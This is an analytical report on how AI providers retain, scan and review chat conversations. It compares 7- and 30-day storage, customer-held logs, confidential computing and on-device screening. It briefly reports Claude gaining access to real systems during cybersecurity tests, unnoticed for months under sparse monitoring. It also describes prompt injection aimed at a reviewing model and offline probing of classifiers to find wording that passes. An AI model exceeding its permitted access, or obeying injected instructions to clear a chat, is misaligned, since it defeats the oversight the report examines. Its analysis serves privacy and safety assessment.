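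The longest retention period for text comes from training rather than safety. *Anthropic Privacy Update*, a news article about Anthropic's 2025 change of terms, lists model training and "safety improvements" as the purposes of the five-year period. Combining the two makes a least intrusive means test almost impossible, since a company could defend five years of storage by citing a safety need that lasts a month. Christakis recommends that the retention period not depend on whether a user allows training. Until companies separate the two purposes, cutting the safety window from 30 days to seven would do little for users who allow training, because the company would keep their chats anyway.

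Some data has no firm retention limit. King and colleagues, cited by Christakis, found that some of the six American developers they studied keep chat data indefinitely. ConductAtlas notes that OpenAI's deletion period does not apply to content the company has already stripped of identifying details and added to training data.

Published retention periods can also disappear. In February, Simon (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether the company still stored Azure OpenAI prompts for up to 30 days. A privacy page had given that figure in September 2024 but no longer did. Assessors should therefore save a dated copy of any policy they rely on.

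### What a longer window exposes

At a steady 10 million conversations a day, a provider that keeps each conversation for 7 days has 70 million in storage, and one that keeps each for 30 days has 300 million. How much protection the shorter period gives depends on who gets access and for how long.

| Event | Conversations exposed, 7-day window | Conversations exposed, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
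| An intruder copies everything once | 70 million | 300 million |
| An intruder copies everything for two weeks | 210 million | 440 million |
| A court stops all deletion for 150 days | 1.57 billion | 1.8 billion |

The shorter window cuts exposure by more than three-quarters in a single theft, but by only about half if the intruder stays for two weeks and copies new conversations as they arrive. An intrusion can realistically last that long. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an API key and had access to an unreleased model for about two weeks before Anthropic found out. They reached no customer data, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out.

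Encryption reduces the damage if an intruder copies stored data but not the keys. Anthropic lets eligible organisations manage their own keys. But as the DeepLearning.AI article points out, monitoring software has to decrypt the data to scan it, wherever it is stored. An intruder who controls that software might be able to read the decrypted data.

A short retention period gives little protection against court orders. In May 2025, the court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI called the newspaper's demand an overreach based on speculation that the logs might help the newspaper's case. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). According to Willison, the obligation ended on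 9 October 2025, with some exceptions.

For about five months, OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days did not hold for most of its users, and a promise of seven days would have failed too. The order required OpenAI to keep the data, which is less intrusive than handing it over, but keeping it makes a later handover possible, since a court can only order a company to hand over data that exists. ZDR customers were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were also unaffected, but only because the order did not cover them, though a different order could include them.

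Police demands usually concern particular people and reach back in time, so how long a provider keeps conversations matters more. If police learn of a crime three weeks after the suspect discussed it with a chatbot, a provider with a 30-day window still has the conversation, while one with a 7-day window does not. Stored conversations can help convict someone who planned a murder, but they can also expose a person who asked an embarrassing question and did nothing wrong. Christakis notes that chatbot conversations lack anything like the professional secrecy that protects what people tell a doctor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the preservation order by calling for an "AI privilege".

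Exceptions for flagged conversations can cancel much of the gain from a short retention window. If the provider flags 1% of its 10 million daily conversations and keeps them for two years, it will eventually hold 73 million flagged conversations, more than the 70 million in the entire 7-day store. If it flags only 0.1%, it will hold 7.3 million. A provider that shortens its ordinary window but flags broadly may therefore expose more people than the shorter window suggests, and most of the people in the two-year store will have done nothing wrong.

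### Choosing between 7 and 30 days

A provider that handles 10 million conversations a day holds 230 million more of them if it keeps each one for 30 days instead of seven. To justify this, it should show how many serious cases it would miss or detect too late with the shorter period. The most useful evidence is the time from first misuse to detection in past cases.

A hypothetical provider has 100 past cases of misuse. It detected 60 within seven days of the first misuse, 25 between the eighth and thirtieth day, and 15 later. Keeping conversations for 7 days would have preserved the complete record in 60 cases, and keeping them for 30 days would have done so in 85. The longer period would not necessarily catch 25 more attackers, because someone who has been active for 20 days may be easy to recognise from the last seven.

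The provider can find out by replaying the cases. For each day of an attack, it runs its detection software on only the previous seven days of conversations and notes whether and when the software flags the account. If the software still catches 20 of the 25 in time, the longer window adds five cases in every 100. Those five could justify a great deal of storage if they are attempts to build a biological weapon, but probably not if they are romance scams.

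Replaying covers only attackers whom the provider caught. A provider that has never kept conversations for more than 30 days also cannot learn from its own records how many attacks take 60 days. Victims and police sometimes know when an attack began, so the provider should include cases that outsiders reported.

No AI provider appears to have published these detection times. Anthropic says it caught several attacks only by looking across many requests, but doesn't say how many days those requests covered. Keeping conversations for 30 days might help a provider detect someone like the activist who misused stolen keys for a month, although a week of attacks on political organisations could have been enough to reveal the pattern.

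The clearest figures on delay concern Anthropic's own operations rather than its customers. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had gained access to real systems. The review began on 23 July, but the earliest incidents were in April, so deleting transcripts after 30 days would have erased the record of them. The gap in the contractors' biology classifiers went unnoticed for 11 months. These cases suggest that serious problems can go undetected for much longer than a month, which supports keeping test records and contractors' transcripts longer. They only weakly support keeping customers' conversations, because Anthropic can store its own test records without storing private chats.

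Storage also helps only if software analyses what the provider stores. According to the blogger's summary of the risk report, monitoring coverage of Anthropic's internal traffic ranged from all of the reasoning output in some common agent systems to about 0.02% of traffic outside the main categories. The cybersecurity test incidents occurred in a part of that traffic with 0.2% coverage. Customer traffic may have much better coverage. A provider that wants to keep conversations for 30 days should still state what share of them its software examines, and how soon. If the software examines everything within two days and never returns to it, the other 28 days need a different justification.

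Keeping data for only seven days is workable for at least one company whose business is investigation. Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras to police, cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of police abuse. Its cameras serve a different purpose from AI misuse monitoring, so seven days may still be too short to catch a patient hacker.

A provider could also keep different data for different periods. It might delete ordinary text after seven days but keep classifier scores and short summaries for 30, so that its software could still connect a new request with a suspicious one from three weeks earlier. It would lose the older request's exact wording, and the scores and summaries would themselves reveal something about the user. Anthropic already keeps safety scores for years, so it should be able to measure how much the older text adds.

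On the public evidence, providers have a reasonable case for storing some conversations for several days, at least where their models could help with serious attacks. They have not justified keeping them for 30 days instead of seven. A provider could test the shorter period before adopting it by keeping 30 days of text but limiting its detection software to the latest seven days for a random half of accounts. It could check those accounts against the full record before deleting anything, and after a few months it would know which attacks the restricted software had missed.

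## Keeping conversations out of the provider's hands

A provider's software can search weeks of conversations for patterns even if none of the provider's staff can open them. Three designs meant to allow this are customer-held logs, confidential computing and on-device screening.

Companies describe all three as private, so an assessor should find out where the text becomes readable, what information leaves that place, and who can act on it.

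| | Customer-held logs | Confidential computing | On-device screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters the scanning system | Stored prompts and answers | Encrypted prompts | Whatever is on the device |
| Where the text is readable | In software run by the provider or a cloud company | Inside the protected hardware | On the device |
| What leaves | An alert to the customer; at OpenAI, also a category and severity to OpenAI | The answer, plus anything the approved software releases | Nothing, or a report, depending on the design |
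| Who can act on a flag | The customer; OpenAI, on its limited signal | The software, by refusing; the operator, only if it receives a signal | The user, or the provider if the device reports |
| What the user must trust | The scanning software and the controls on it | The chip maker, the approved software and the data centre's physical security | Whoever chooses and updates the targets |

### Customer-held logs

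Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that it entered public beta in November. The steps below follow Pogorelec's (2026) description in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

1. An employee or a program sends a prompt. Real-time classifiers check it as usual and the model answers.
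2. The prompt and answer go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
3. Monitoring software reads the stored conversations and looks for patterns across them.
4. If it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or feed into its existing alarm systems. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up in its own logs.

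When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the scan and other safeguards instead of Anthropic, and the data never leaves the cloud company's environment. An assessor therefore has to know how a customer reaches Claude before deciding whose software and staff to ask about.

A customer can also use only part of the design. In its September announcement, Anthropic offered customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A bank that has turned on the first two but not the third keeps its logs in its own storage but may not have ruled out human review by Anthropic.

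OpenAI had previewed Private Safety Processing two weeks earlier, on 19 August. It works in much the same way for zero data retention (ZDR) customers, whose content stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

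OpenAI said it would start rolling the system out in September and publish a technical white paper the same month, but the paper does not seem to have appeared by early December. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, found the system listed in late November on the product page for Private Intelligence, OpenAI's privacy package for businesses. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a general launch, so it seems to offer the system to some customers but has not yet publicly explained how it works.

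#### Who receives the alert

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, summarised OpenAI's approach in August as leaving the case with the customer and the alert with the vendor, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic's September design sends the alert to the customer too, and its announcement doesn't make clear what, if anything, Anthropic receives.

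Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A company wants to know that a thief is using its API key, or that one of its own AI agents is breaking into an internal database. The company can also check facts that the provider can't, such as whether its security team had authorised a test. Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, delegating tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials from one session to the next. If those agents had been running on a stolen business account, the account's owner would have had good reason to stop them.

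Sending Safety Cases to the customer works badly when the customer is the attacker. A front company that used Claude to break into networks would receive a Safety Case about its own crime, which would mostly warn it to change its methods. An honest customer may also ignore an alert because its security team is busy. OpenAI's limited signal partly protects against both problems because OpenAI can suspend an account without waiting for the customer. But OpenAI may suspend an innocent customer without seeing the text that would have cleared it, although the customer can share that text to appeal.

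Separate logs also make it harder to connect attacks on different customers. The activist who used several organisations' stolen keys would have left part of the evidence in each one's storage. Connecting the parts requires some information to pass between the scans. OpenAI could notice that five customers had produced the same type of severe alert in one afternoon, but if only the customers receive alerts, they would have to tell each other or the provider. A provider that uses customer-held logs should state whether any information crosses between customers, because this affects how much misuse the system catches and how separate the logs are.

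#### How private the logs are

Under EFS, software that Anthropic or a cloud company operates reads a store of past conversations. ZDR leaves no such store for the provider's software to search, so Anthropic went too far when it described EFS as giving customers "complete privacy", the same as ZDR, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

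EFS is therefore less intrusive than storage by Anthropic and more intrusive than ZDR. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that customers must keep the logs for the same 30 days as before, so moving the logs does not show whether seven days would be enough. Anthropic's announcement mentions only "a rolling window".

Keeping conversations in each customer's own storage reduces what a single thief could take, because someone who breaks into one customer's storage gets only that customer's conversations. But the scanning software needs access to many customers' logs, so an intruder who controlled it might still reach them all. Customers can limit this risk by recording each time the software uses their keys and withdrawing the keys if something looks wrong.

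Lawsuits are harder to predict. A court can order the customer to hand over its own logs, like any other business record. According to the same article, neither company has said whether someone suing the provider could also obtain them. American civil procedure lets one side demand documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". A provider whose software can read the logs every day, but whose staff cannot export them, could argue that it has none of the three, though its opponent would probably argue that it has control.

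This design may not make the people who write the prompts feel any better protected. Businesses asked for it because they wanted their own cleared staff to do any reading, which makes sense for a law firm's privileged documents. But if an employee uses Claude at work to ask about a medical problem, the person who reads the conversation may now be a colleague instead of a stranger at Anthropic. Bogdan Bărbulescu's complaint was about this kind of reader. The employee's privacy is a separate interest from the company's confidentiality, and a least intrusive means test limited to the paying customer's interests will miss it.

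Outsiders cannot yet check much of this. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation, but thinks verification is the hard part. He also points out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without remembering something. Anyone assessing a system advertised as retaining nothing should ask what it remembers, where, and for how long.

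### Confidential computing

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI began testing a stronger form of separation, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes it as keeping prompts and responses encrypted in isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. Private Inference is in the same package as Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI introduced at its developer conference in September.

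The verification relies on remote attestation, a way for a distant computer to prove which software it is running. In a typical system it works like this:

1. When the server starts, its chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs that hash with a secret key built into it by the manufacturer.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions.
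4. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that server can open it.
5. The server decrypts the prompt inside a protected part of its hardware, runs the model, and returns an encrypted answer.

If the operator changes the software, its hash changes and the user's device will not send anything. The device can therefore check limits on what staff may do, which users would otherwise have to take on trust, as long as the chip is sound and someone has examined the approved software.

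Apple and Meta built systems of this kind before OpenAI. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers delete the user's data after answering, give administrators no way to log in and look at a request, and can release only the types of log entry that Apple specified in advance. Apple also publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it. Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 so that WhatsApp could offer summaries and writing suggestions without Meta or WhatsApp reading the messages.

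#### What misuse checks can run inside

A classifier can run on protected hardware alongside the model. The model has to process the prompt there anyway, so a classifier can process it too and block the answer without anyone outside needing to know. Real-time screening can do everything there that it can do under zero data retention (ZDR).

Apple's and Meta's systems are designed to make anything beyond that difficult. Both send requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address. Both also use anonymous credentials, which show that a request comes from a legitimate user without showing which one. These measures prevent an insider from singling out one person's requests, but they also prevent the operator from linking a suspicious request to one the same person sent the day before, or from banning the sender. Neither company's original description of its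 system appears to include a way to report misuse to staff based on content.

That was a reasonable choice for summarising messages and rewriting emails, which are of little use to an attacker. An assessor can learn less from it about a model that can break into networks. Apple and Meta have shown that a company can serve AI to a huge number of people without being able to read their requests, but not that it can also detect an attack spread over two weeks.

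OpenAI would have to combine the two. A system for its most capable models could keep the account's identity attached to each request, let software compare requests inside the protected hardware, and release only a narrow signal. Attestation could then prove how narrow the signal is, which would make it useful for monitoring as well as for privacy. If the approved software can report only one of 16 categories at one of four severities, there are 64 possible messages, so each alert carries at most six bits of information. A page of English contains several thousand. The software could not send out a conversation in a single alert, though "biological weapons, severe" would still be a serious thing to report about someone.

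Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, argues for this general approach in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. The talk presents encryption, confidential computing and attestation as ways to have strong safeguards without routine human access. It also lists unsolved problems that matter to an assessor, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

Appeals are difficult because the provider has nothing to reread when a user disputes a flag. The user can supply the conversation, but the provider needs a way to confirm that the user hasn't edited it, such as a signature that the server attached when it sent the answer. Similarly, if an agent does something destructive, investigators may want records that the system was built not to release.

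In an attested system, someone outside the provider should examine each new version of a classifier. Otherwise, the provider could change what the classifier looks for and add the new hash to the approved list. Publishing the classifier would let anyone examine it, but attackers could then practise against their own copy until they found wording that passed. An independent auditor could instead inspect the classifier in confidence and sign its hash, while the provider publishes the rest of the software, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

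#### What can still go wrong

Confidential computing protects data from an operator with physical access to the hardware only if the hardware can resist physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called *TEE.fail*. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic, and recovered secret keys from machines protected by current Intel and AMD technology. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine look protected.

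The attack requires physical access, so it is of little use to a remote hacker. But the data centre's operator has that access, and is the party that confidential computing is supposed to exclude. It would be odd for a large provider to secretly attack its own servers, and cameras and outside inspections make this harder. Confidential computing seems to make casual or unauthorised reading by staff much more difficult, but a determined operator, perhaps acting under a government order, could still try to get round it.

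A least intrusive means test has to compare the hardware with the alternative, which is usually a database that authorised employees can open. The hardware does not need to be perfect to be a considerable improvement on such a database.

### Screening on the user's own device

Apple's 2021 plan to look for child sexual abuse material on iPhones is the best-known attempt at on-device screening. It would have covered only photos that a user was about to upload to iCloud, Apple's online storage. The phone would have computed a hash of each photo and compared it with hashes of known abuse images. The software was designed to produce the same hash even if someone had resized or slightly altered the picture. The phone would then have uploaded the photo with an encrypted "voucher" containing the result of the comparison.

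The cryptography hid match results from the phone and prevented Apple from opening any voucher until the account had about 30 matches. A reviewer could then see low-resolution copies of the matching photos, and Apple would report the user to NCMEC if the photos were abuse images. In theory, this was less intrusive than scanning everything on a server, which other companies were already doing.

The threshold was the cleverest part. Apple assumed that at worst one harmless photo in a million would match by mistake. Someone with 100,000 photos would then expect 0.1 false matches. If errors are independent and rare, the chance of at least *k* false matches among *n* photos, each with error rate *p*, is roughly

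(n × p)ᵏ / k!

If n × p = 0.1 and k = 30, the probability of wrongly flagging an account is far below Apple's target of one in a trillion per year.

A threshold would do much less for conversations. Google's probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, so a security tester who asked 1,000 of them would collect about 67 false flags, far exceeding a threshold of 30. The formula fails because the errors are not independent. They fall repeatedly on the same people, whose everyday work looks like misuse. Providers sometimes say that requiring several flags protects honest users, and an assessor should ask to see how the requirement affects security staff and biologists in particular.

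#### Why Apple dropped it

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, a month after announcing it, and abandoned it in December 2022. Fourteen computer scientists, including several inventors of modern cryptography, wrote the most thorough criticism, *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). It argues that scanning on people's own devices endangers everyone's privacy and security while giving the police help that is doubtful at best.

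One of their objections is that the system can easily be turned to other targets. Software that compares photos with a list works equally well whatever is on the list, and users cannot tell from a hash whether it represents an abuse image or a protest poster. Apple planned to include only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. Abelson and colleagues considered such safeguards matters of policy, which a government could press a company to change. Classifiers that interpret text are even harder to check, because their millions of weights don't plainly show what they look for.

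Their second argument is that suspects can tamper with screening on a phone more easily than on a server, because they control the phone and can take its software apart. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, developers had extracted an early version of the hashing software from existing iPhones and produced two different images with the same hash. People could use such collisions to get an innocent person flagged, and access to the software also helps offenders alter real abuse images until they no longer match.

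They also object to moving the search from the company's servers to the user's phone. Uploading a photo to a server gives the company a copy. A phone also holds many things its owner has shared with no one, and once it contains scanning software, only a setting limits the search to photos being uploaded to the cloud. Apple eventually came to a similar view. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

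Supporters could answer that companies and governments can misuse any scanning system, including those on servers, and that a narrow search on the phone would have let Apple fully encrypt the photos in its cloud. That would have been a real gain in privacy. The objection about retargeting doesn't show that Apple would have given in to pressure, but a system on more than a billion devices would have been an unusually tempting target for it.

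#### Whether it could work for AI models

On-device screening has an additional weakness for chatbots, because it usually gives the user no extra privacy. The prompt goes to the provider's servers to be answered, and a classifier there can check it. Checking the prompt on the phone first keeps it from the provider only if the phone then withholds it.

The device also has less information. It might compare a user's conversations over several weeks, which is more than a classifier can do under ZDR, but it has no access to what the user does on other devices or accounts. In the dating fraud, each phone held at most a fragment of the evidence. Attackers who use a stolen API key send requests from their own programs, so the provider may have no device on which to install a classifier.

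Tampering is a bigger problem for text than for photos. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can try thousands of rewordings offline, where the provider can't see the repeated failures that would look suspicious on a server. An attacker can also write a program that skips the check. Phones, like servers, can attest to the software they run, but requiring this would exclude most business use of an API.

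On-device screening makes more sense when it reports nothing to anyone. Alongside the photo plan, Apple announced a feature that detects nudity in images sent to or from children in its Messages app. Apple released it in December 2021 after dropping a proposal to notify parents of younger children. It blurs the picture and warns the child without notifying Apple. The feature attracted far less opposition in this form. An AI company's app could similarly warn users before they send a password or a patient's name. That would protect users but wouldn't catch anyone who intends harm, so a least intrusive means test should treat it as a way to reduce what the provider collects, not as a substitute for misuse monitoring.

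If a model is small enough to run entirely on a phone, no prompt leaves the device. A classifier can still stop some harmful answers, unless the user removes it. Such models are less capable than the ones whose conversations providers want to store.

### What Anthropic's change of course shows

Anthropic presented its 30-day storage rule in June as necessary for its most capable models. OpenAI previewed an alternative ten weeks later, and Anthropic announced its own after twelve. These announcements do not show that the rule was unnecessary from the start, because a system can be announced before it works. Anthropic could not have chosen EFS on 9 June because it did not exist yet. EFS took about five and a half months to reach public beta, and Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come.

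Anthropic could have built EFS first. It spent the summer designing EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank whose failure would threaten the global financial system. Their objections to storage were predictable, since many already had ZDR agreements for the same reasons. Starting a few months earlier would have meant either launching later or launching only to customers who accepted storage. The launch was roughly limited to those customers anyway, as many businesses declined the model.

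The temporary ZDR exemption is stronger evidence against the rule than EFS is, because it needed no new technology. Anthropic already offered ZDR on older models and had real-time classifiers for Fable, so it could have made the same offer in June.

A good reply is that a rule can be necessary for most customers but not for a vetted hospital. Anthropic knows who the exempted customers are and still runs real-time classifiers and enforcement on their traffic. Even under ordinary zero-data-retention agreements, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it would still have a record that an account had triggered them repeatedly.

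But this reply implies that the June rule was too broad, because it applied to the vetted hospital too. Between June and September, those customers could have had a less intrusive arrangement that Anthropic later considered safe enough. Perhaps Anthropic learned over the summer that attacks through such accounts were rare. It may also have accepted more risk because it was losing business. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for a stock market listing. Anthropic has not published figures that would distinguish between the two explanations.

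EFS also weakens one of the original reasons for storage. In June, Anthropic wanted the stored data partly to refine its classifiers. Under EFS, neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies may use the conversations to train models or classifiers, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic may still learn enough from customers who keep the default storage, in which case it never needed every customer's conversations for that purpose.

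The change could provide evidence about what storage adds. Some customers had 30-day storage in the summer, ZDR in the autumn, and then EFS. If the first month of EFS produced many serious Safety Cases that the real-time classifiers had missed, Anthropic could argue that the months of ZDR were risky and that cross-conversation scanning is worth its intrusion. If it produced almost none, the case for scanning these customers' logs would be weak. Customers hold the results, so Anthropic would need to ask them for counts of confirmed and dismissed cases, which they could give without revealing any conversations.

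EFS had no alternative in June but had one by the end of November, and the main change in between was that customers with bargaining power objected. Under a least intrusive means test, a provider that says it has no less intrusive option should therefore also explain what it has tried to build.

### Why consumers are left out

None of these protections covers people with ordinary accounts. Private Safety Processing is for eligible business and API customers, and Axios reports that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not cover its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. EFS is only for organisations. Businesses must apply for access, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that submitting the form does not guarantee access. A therapist using a large hospital's account may get stronger protection than one who works alone and pays for Claude monthly, although their notes are equally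 sensitive.

Providers have several possible reasons for the difference, and some are better than others.

Consumers want to reopen an old chat on a new phone, so someone must store the text, but the provider doesn't need to be able to read it. Password managers have synchronised encrypted data between devices for years. In December 2025, Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of the messaging app Signal, launched Confer, a chatbot that combines encrypted chats with confidential computing for ordinary users. Confer relies on open-weight models, so it faces less pressure to monitor, but it shows that the privacy half of the design can work for consumers.

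A company has a security team that can investigate a Safety Case. On a personal account, the only person to alert is the user, who may be the suspect. This is a good reason not to copy EFS for personal accounts, but it is a weaker objection to OpenAI's design, because there the provider receives a limited signal and can act on it.

**The provider doesn't know who its consumer users are.** Anyone with an email address can open a consumer account, including someone the provider banned the previous week. This is the strongest reason, because Anthropic relies on vetting when it agrees not to store a business's conversations. It justifies closer automated checks on new and anonymous accounts, but it doesn't show that employees must be able to read the chats of someone who has paid with the same card for two years.

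**Consumers have less bargaining power.** No provider gives this as a reason for treating them differently from businesses, but it probably explains much of the difference. Businesses could refuse to buy Fable 5, and they helped design the replacement. An individual subscriber who objects can only leave, and few providers would notice. In European law, this cannot count in the provider's favour, because the GDPR protects the individual whose data the provider processes, regardless of how much that person or an employer pays. A provider that offers businesses a way to monitor without reading has shown that the method is at least technically possible, and should explain why it would not reasonably work for consumers.

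OpenAI may intend to extend its new system, Private Inference, to consumers. The headline of IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026) calls the test of the system a first step towards private AI for everyone, though the test is mainly for workplaces. OpenAI has given no date for a consumer version.

#### A sealed mode for consumers

Christakis has proposed that chatbots offer a "Sealed Mode". With the parts that companies have already built or are testing, one could work as follows:

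1. The user's phone creates the encryption key, and the provider stores chats that it has no key to open.
2. When the user sends a message, the phone lets attested hardware decrypt it together with the past week's chats.
3. The model answers, and a classifier checks the new message against the older ones.
4. The hardware can report only a category and severity to the provider, attached to the account.
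5. After a severe report, the provider may limit the account to a weaker model or suspend it. The user can unlock the relevant chat for a reviewer to contest the decision.

This would give consumers about the same protection that OpenAI's business customers have. The provider could still detect a plan that develops over several days, but it could detect one person using many accounts only by comparing signals and payment details.

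The main objection to the sealed mode is that misusers would choose it. Suppose a provider has a million conversations a day, of which 100 involve real misuse, and 1% of conversations move to the sealed mode. If half the misuse moves with them, 50 of the 10,000 sealed conversations are harmful, or one in 200, which is fifty times the rate across all conversations. A provider could fairly respond with stricter automatic limits, for example by sending all sealed requests about software exploits to a weaker model. Users could then at least choose between more privacy and fewer refusals. Making the mode the default would largely remove the problem, because honest users would no longer have to opt in, but the provider would lose training data and might need a good deal more computing power.

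Wrongful suspensions are a more serious difficulty. Most flags are wrong, and in this mode no one can correct them unless the user agrees to show the chat. Someone who wrote about an assault or an illness might prefer to lose the account. Consent given under that pressure isn't very free, but consumers have even less say now, because a reviewer can open their chats without asking. The provider could reduce the pressure by suspending only the risky capability and letting the user show only the flagged exchange.

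The design works worst for threats to someone's life. The provider can't learn from a signal that reads "violence, severe" who is in danger or how soon, and it may be too late by the time the user decides whether to unlock the chat. A provider could let the hardware release the text in that category alone, under rules that an outside auditor has checked. The exception would have to stay narrow, since each added category would make the sealed mode more like ordinary storage.

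## When a person may read a flagged conversation

In a sealed mode, the user would decide whether a reviewer could open a disputed chat. On today's consumer accounts, the provider decides, and the user usually doesn't find out. Christakis thinks users care about this more than about almost any other privacy question. Yet human review also protects users, because most flags are wrong and a reviewer can dismiss them before anyone loses an account.

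### What a reader adds and what reading costs

An assessor should ask what a human reviewer adds beyond a second automated check. The usual argument for human review is that people understand context, but an AI model can also read the surrounding messages.

One benefit of human review is that people make different mistakes from classifiers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper on how Anthropic analyses usage, reports that the company's classifiers often wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They also flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. A person would dismiss either flag at a glance. People are also harder to manipulate. A misuser can hide instructions in a chat that tell a reviewing model to call it harmless, but this trick, called prompt injection, is unlikely to work on a person.

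A person can also investigate beyond the chat. In one of Anthropic's cases, many accounts were used to ask Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinated, and removed them. Even so, reading conversations and investigating accounts will not always show whether a security tester had permission.

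The user loses privacy as soon as a stranger opens the chat, and dismissing the flag doesn't restore it. In the earlier example of two-stage screening, 92 of every 100 flagged conversations were harmless, so most of this loss falls on honest users. People who never used the service can lose privacy too, such as a patient whose symptoms a nurse describes. Hiding the username helps only partly, because a chat may contain names or details that identify its author. Reviewing flagged conversations can also harm the reviewers, because the work is repetitive and the content may be distressing.

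### What providers do now

The table shows what the providers of five consumer chatbots disclosed in February 2026, according to Christakis. The entry on who reads Claude chats comes from Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* and covers only review to improve the model.

| Chatbot | Stated reasons for human review | Who may read | Stated protection |
|---|---|---|---|
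| ChatGPT | Safety, misuse investigations, support, improving the service | Staff and contractors | Confidentiality agreements |
| Gemini | Safety, feedback, improving Google's models | Human reviewers | Google disconnects the chat from the user's account |
| Claude | Safety, security incidents, improving Claude if the user's settings allow it | A small number of people who work on training | Anthropic separates the chat from the user's ID |
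| Grok | Improving the model, security incidents, misuse, legal duties | "Authorized personnel" | Limits on access |
| DeepSeek | Security and operations | Authorised personnel | Limits on access |

Four of the five providers give both safety and improvement as reasons for people to read chats, so a user can't tell from the terms why someone might read a particular one. Providers tend to say that people read only some chats, but rarely say how those chats are chosen. An assessor should also ask whether contractors review chats flagged for safety or only rate replies, because a provider has less direct control over another company's employees.

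Anthropic describes stricter controls for the business data it stores from its Fable and Mythos models. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can do so, through a controlled route. Each time a reviewer opens a conversation, the system records the access in a tamper-proof log, and the reviewer cannot prevent this. Eligible organisations can also get logs of who had access. Organisations that use customer-held logs can have their own staff read the conversations instead.

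Anthropic gives a flag as one example of what can trigger controlled access, so an assessor should ask for the full list. A log is also of little use unless someone outside the review team checks it. Anthropic's page on consumer accounts doesn't mention a similar log, although a stranger reading a private person's chat is at least as serious an intrusion as a stranger reading a company's.

### Reading to improve the model: Project Lily

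*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the replies. The programme, Project Lily, is meant to improve the chatbot rather than to catch misuse. Internal documents showed contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and stop presenting itself as human. That aim is serious, since several lawsuits partly blame an overly flattering earlier model for users' suicides.

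A least intrusive means test gives a different answer for safety review than for Project Lily, which aims to improve replies. Safety review can't rely on volunteers, because attackers won't volunteer. To improve replies, a provider can ask users to donate chats or pay people to write them. Those chats would be less representative, so the model might improve more slowly, but using them wouldn't let any attacker escape detection.

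Safety review and the rating of replies also affect different people. A safety reviewer opens a chat because something in it looked dangerous, while a contractor who rates replies mostly opens ordinary chats from users who did nothing to prompt a review.

Someone who rates replies never needs to know who wrote the prompt, whereas a safety reviewer may need the account's history. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Project Lily's contractors don't see usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Contractors may need some of this to judge whether a reply used the memory well, but OpenAI could show them only the memories that the reply relied on. Before contractors see the text, OpenAI runs it through software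 that removes personal information, but the company says the software can miss uncommon identifiers.

Anthropic also confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models when users' settings allow it. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reported that contractors for Meta said they had seen phone numbers, email addresses and selfies in chats with its AI. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that those on personalisation projects may access certain personal information.

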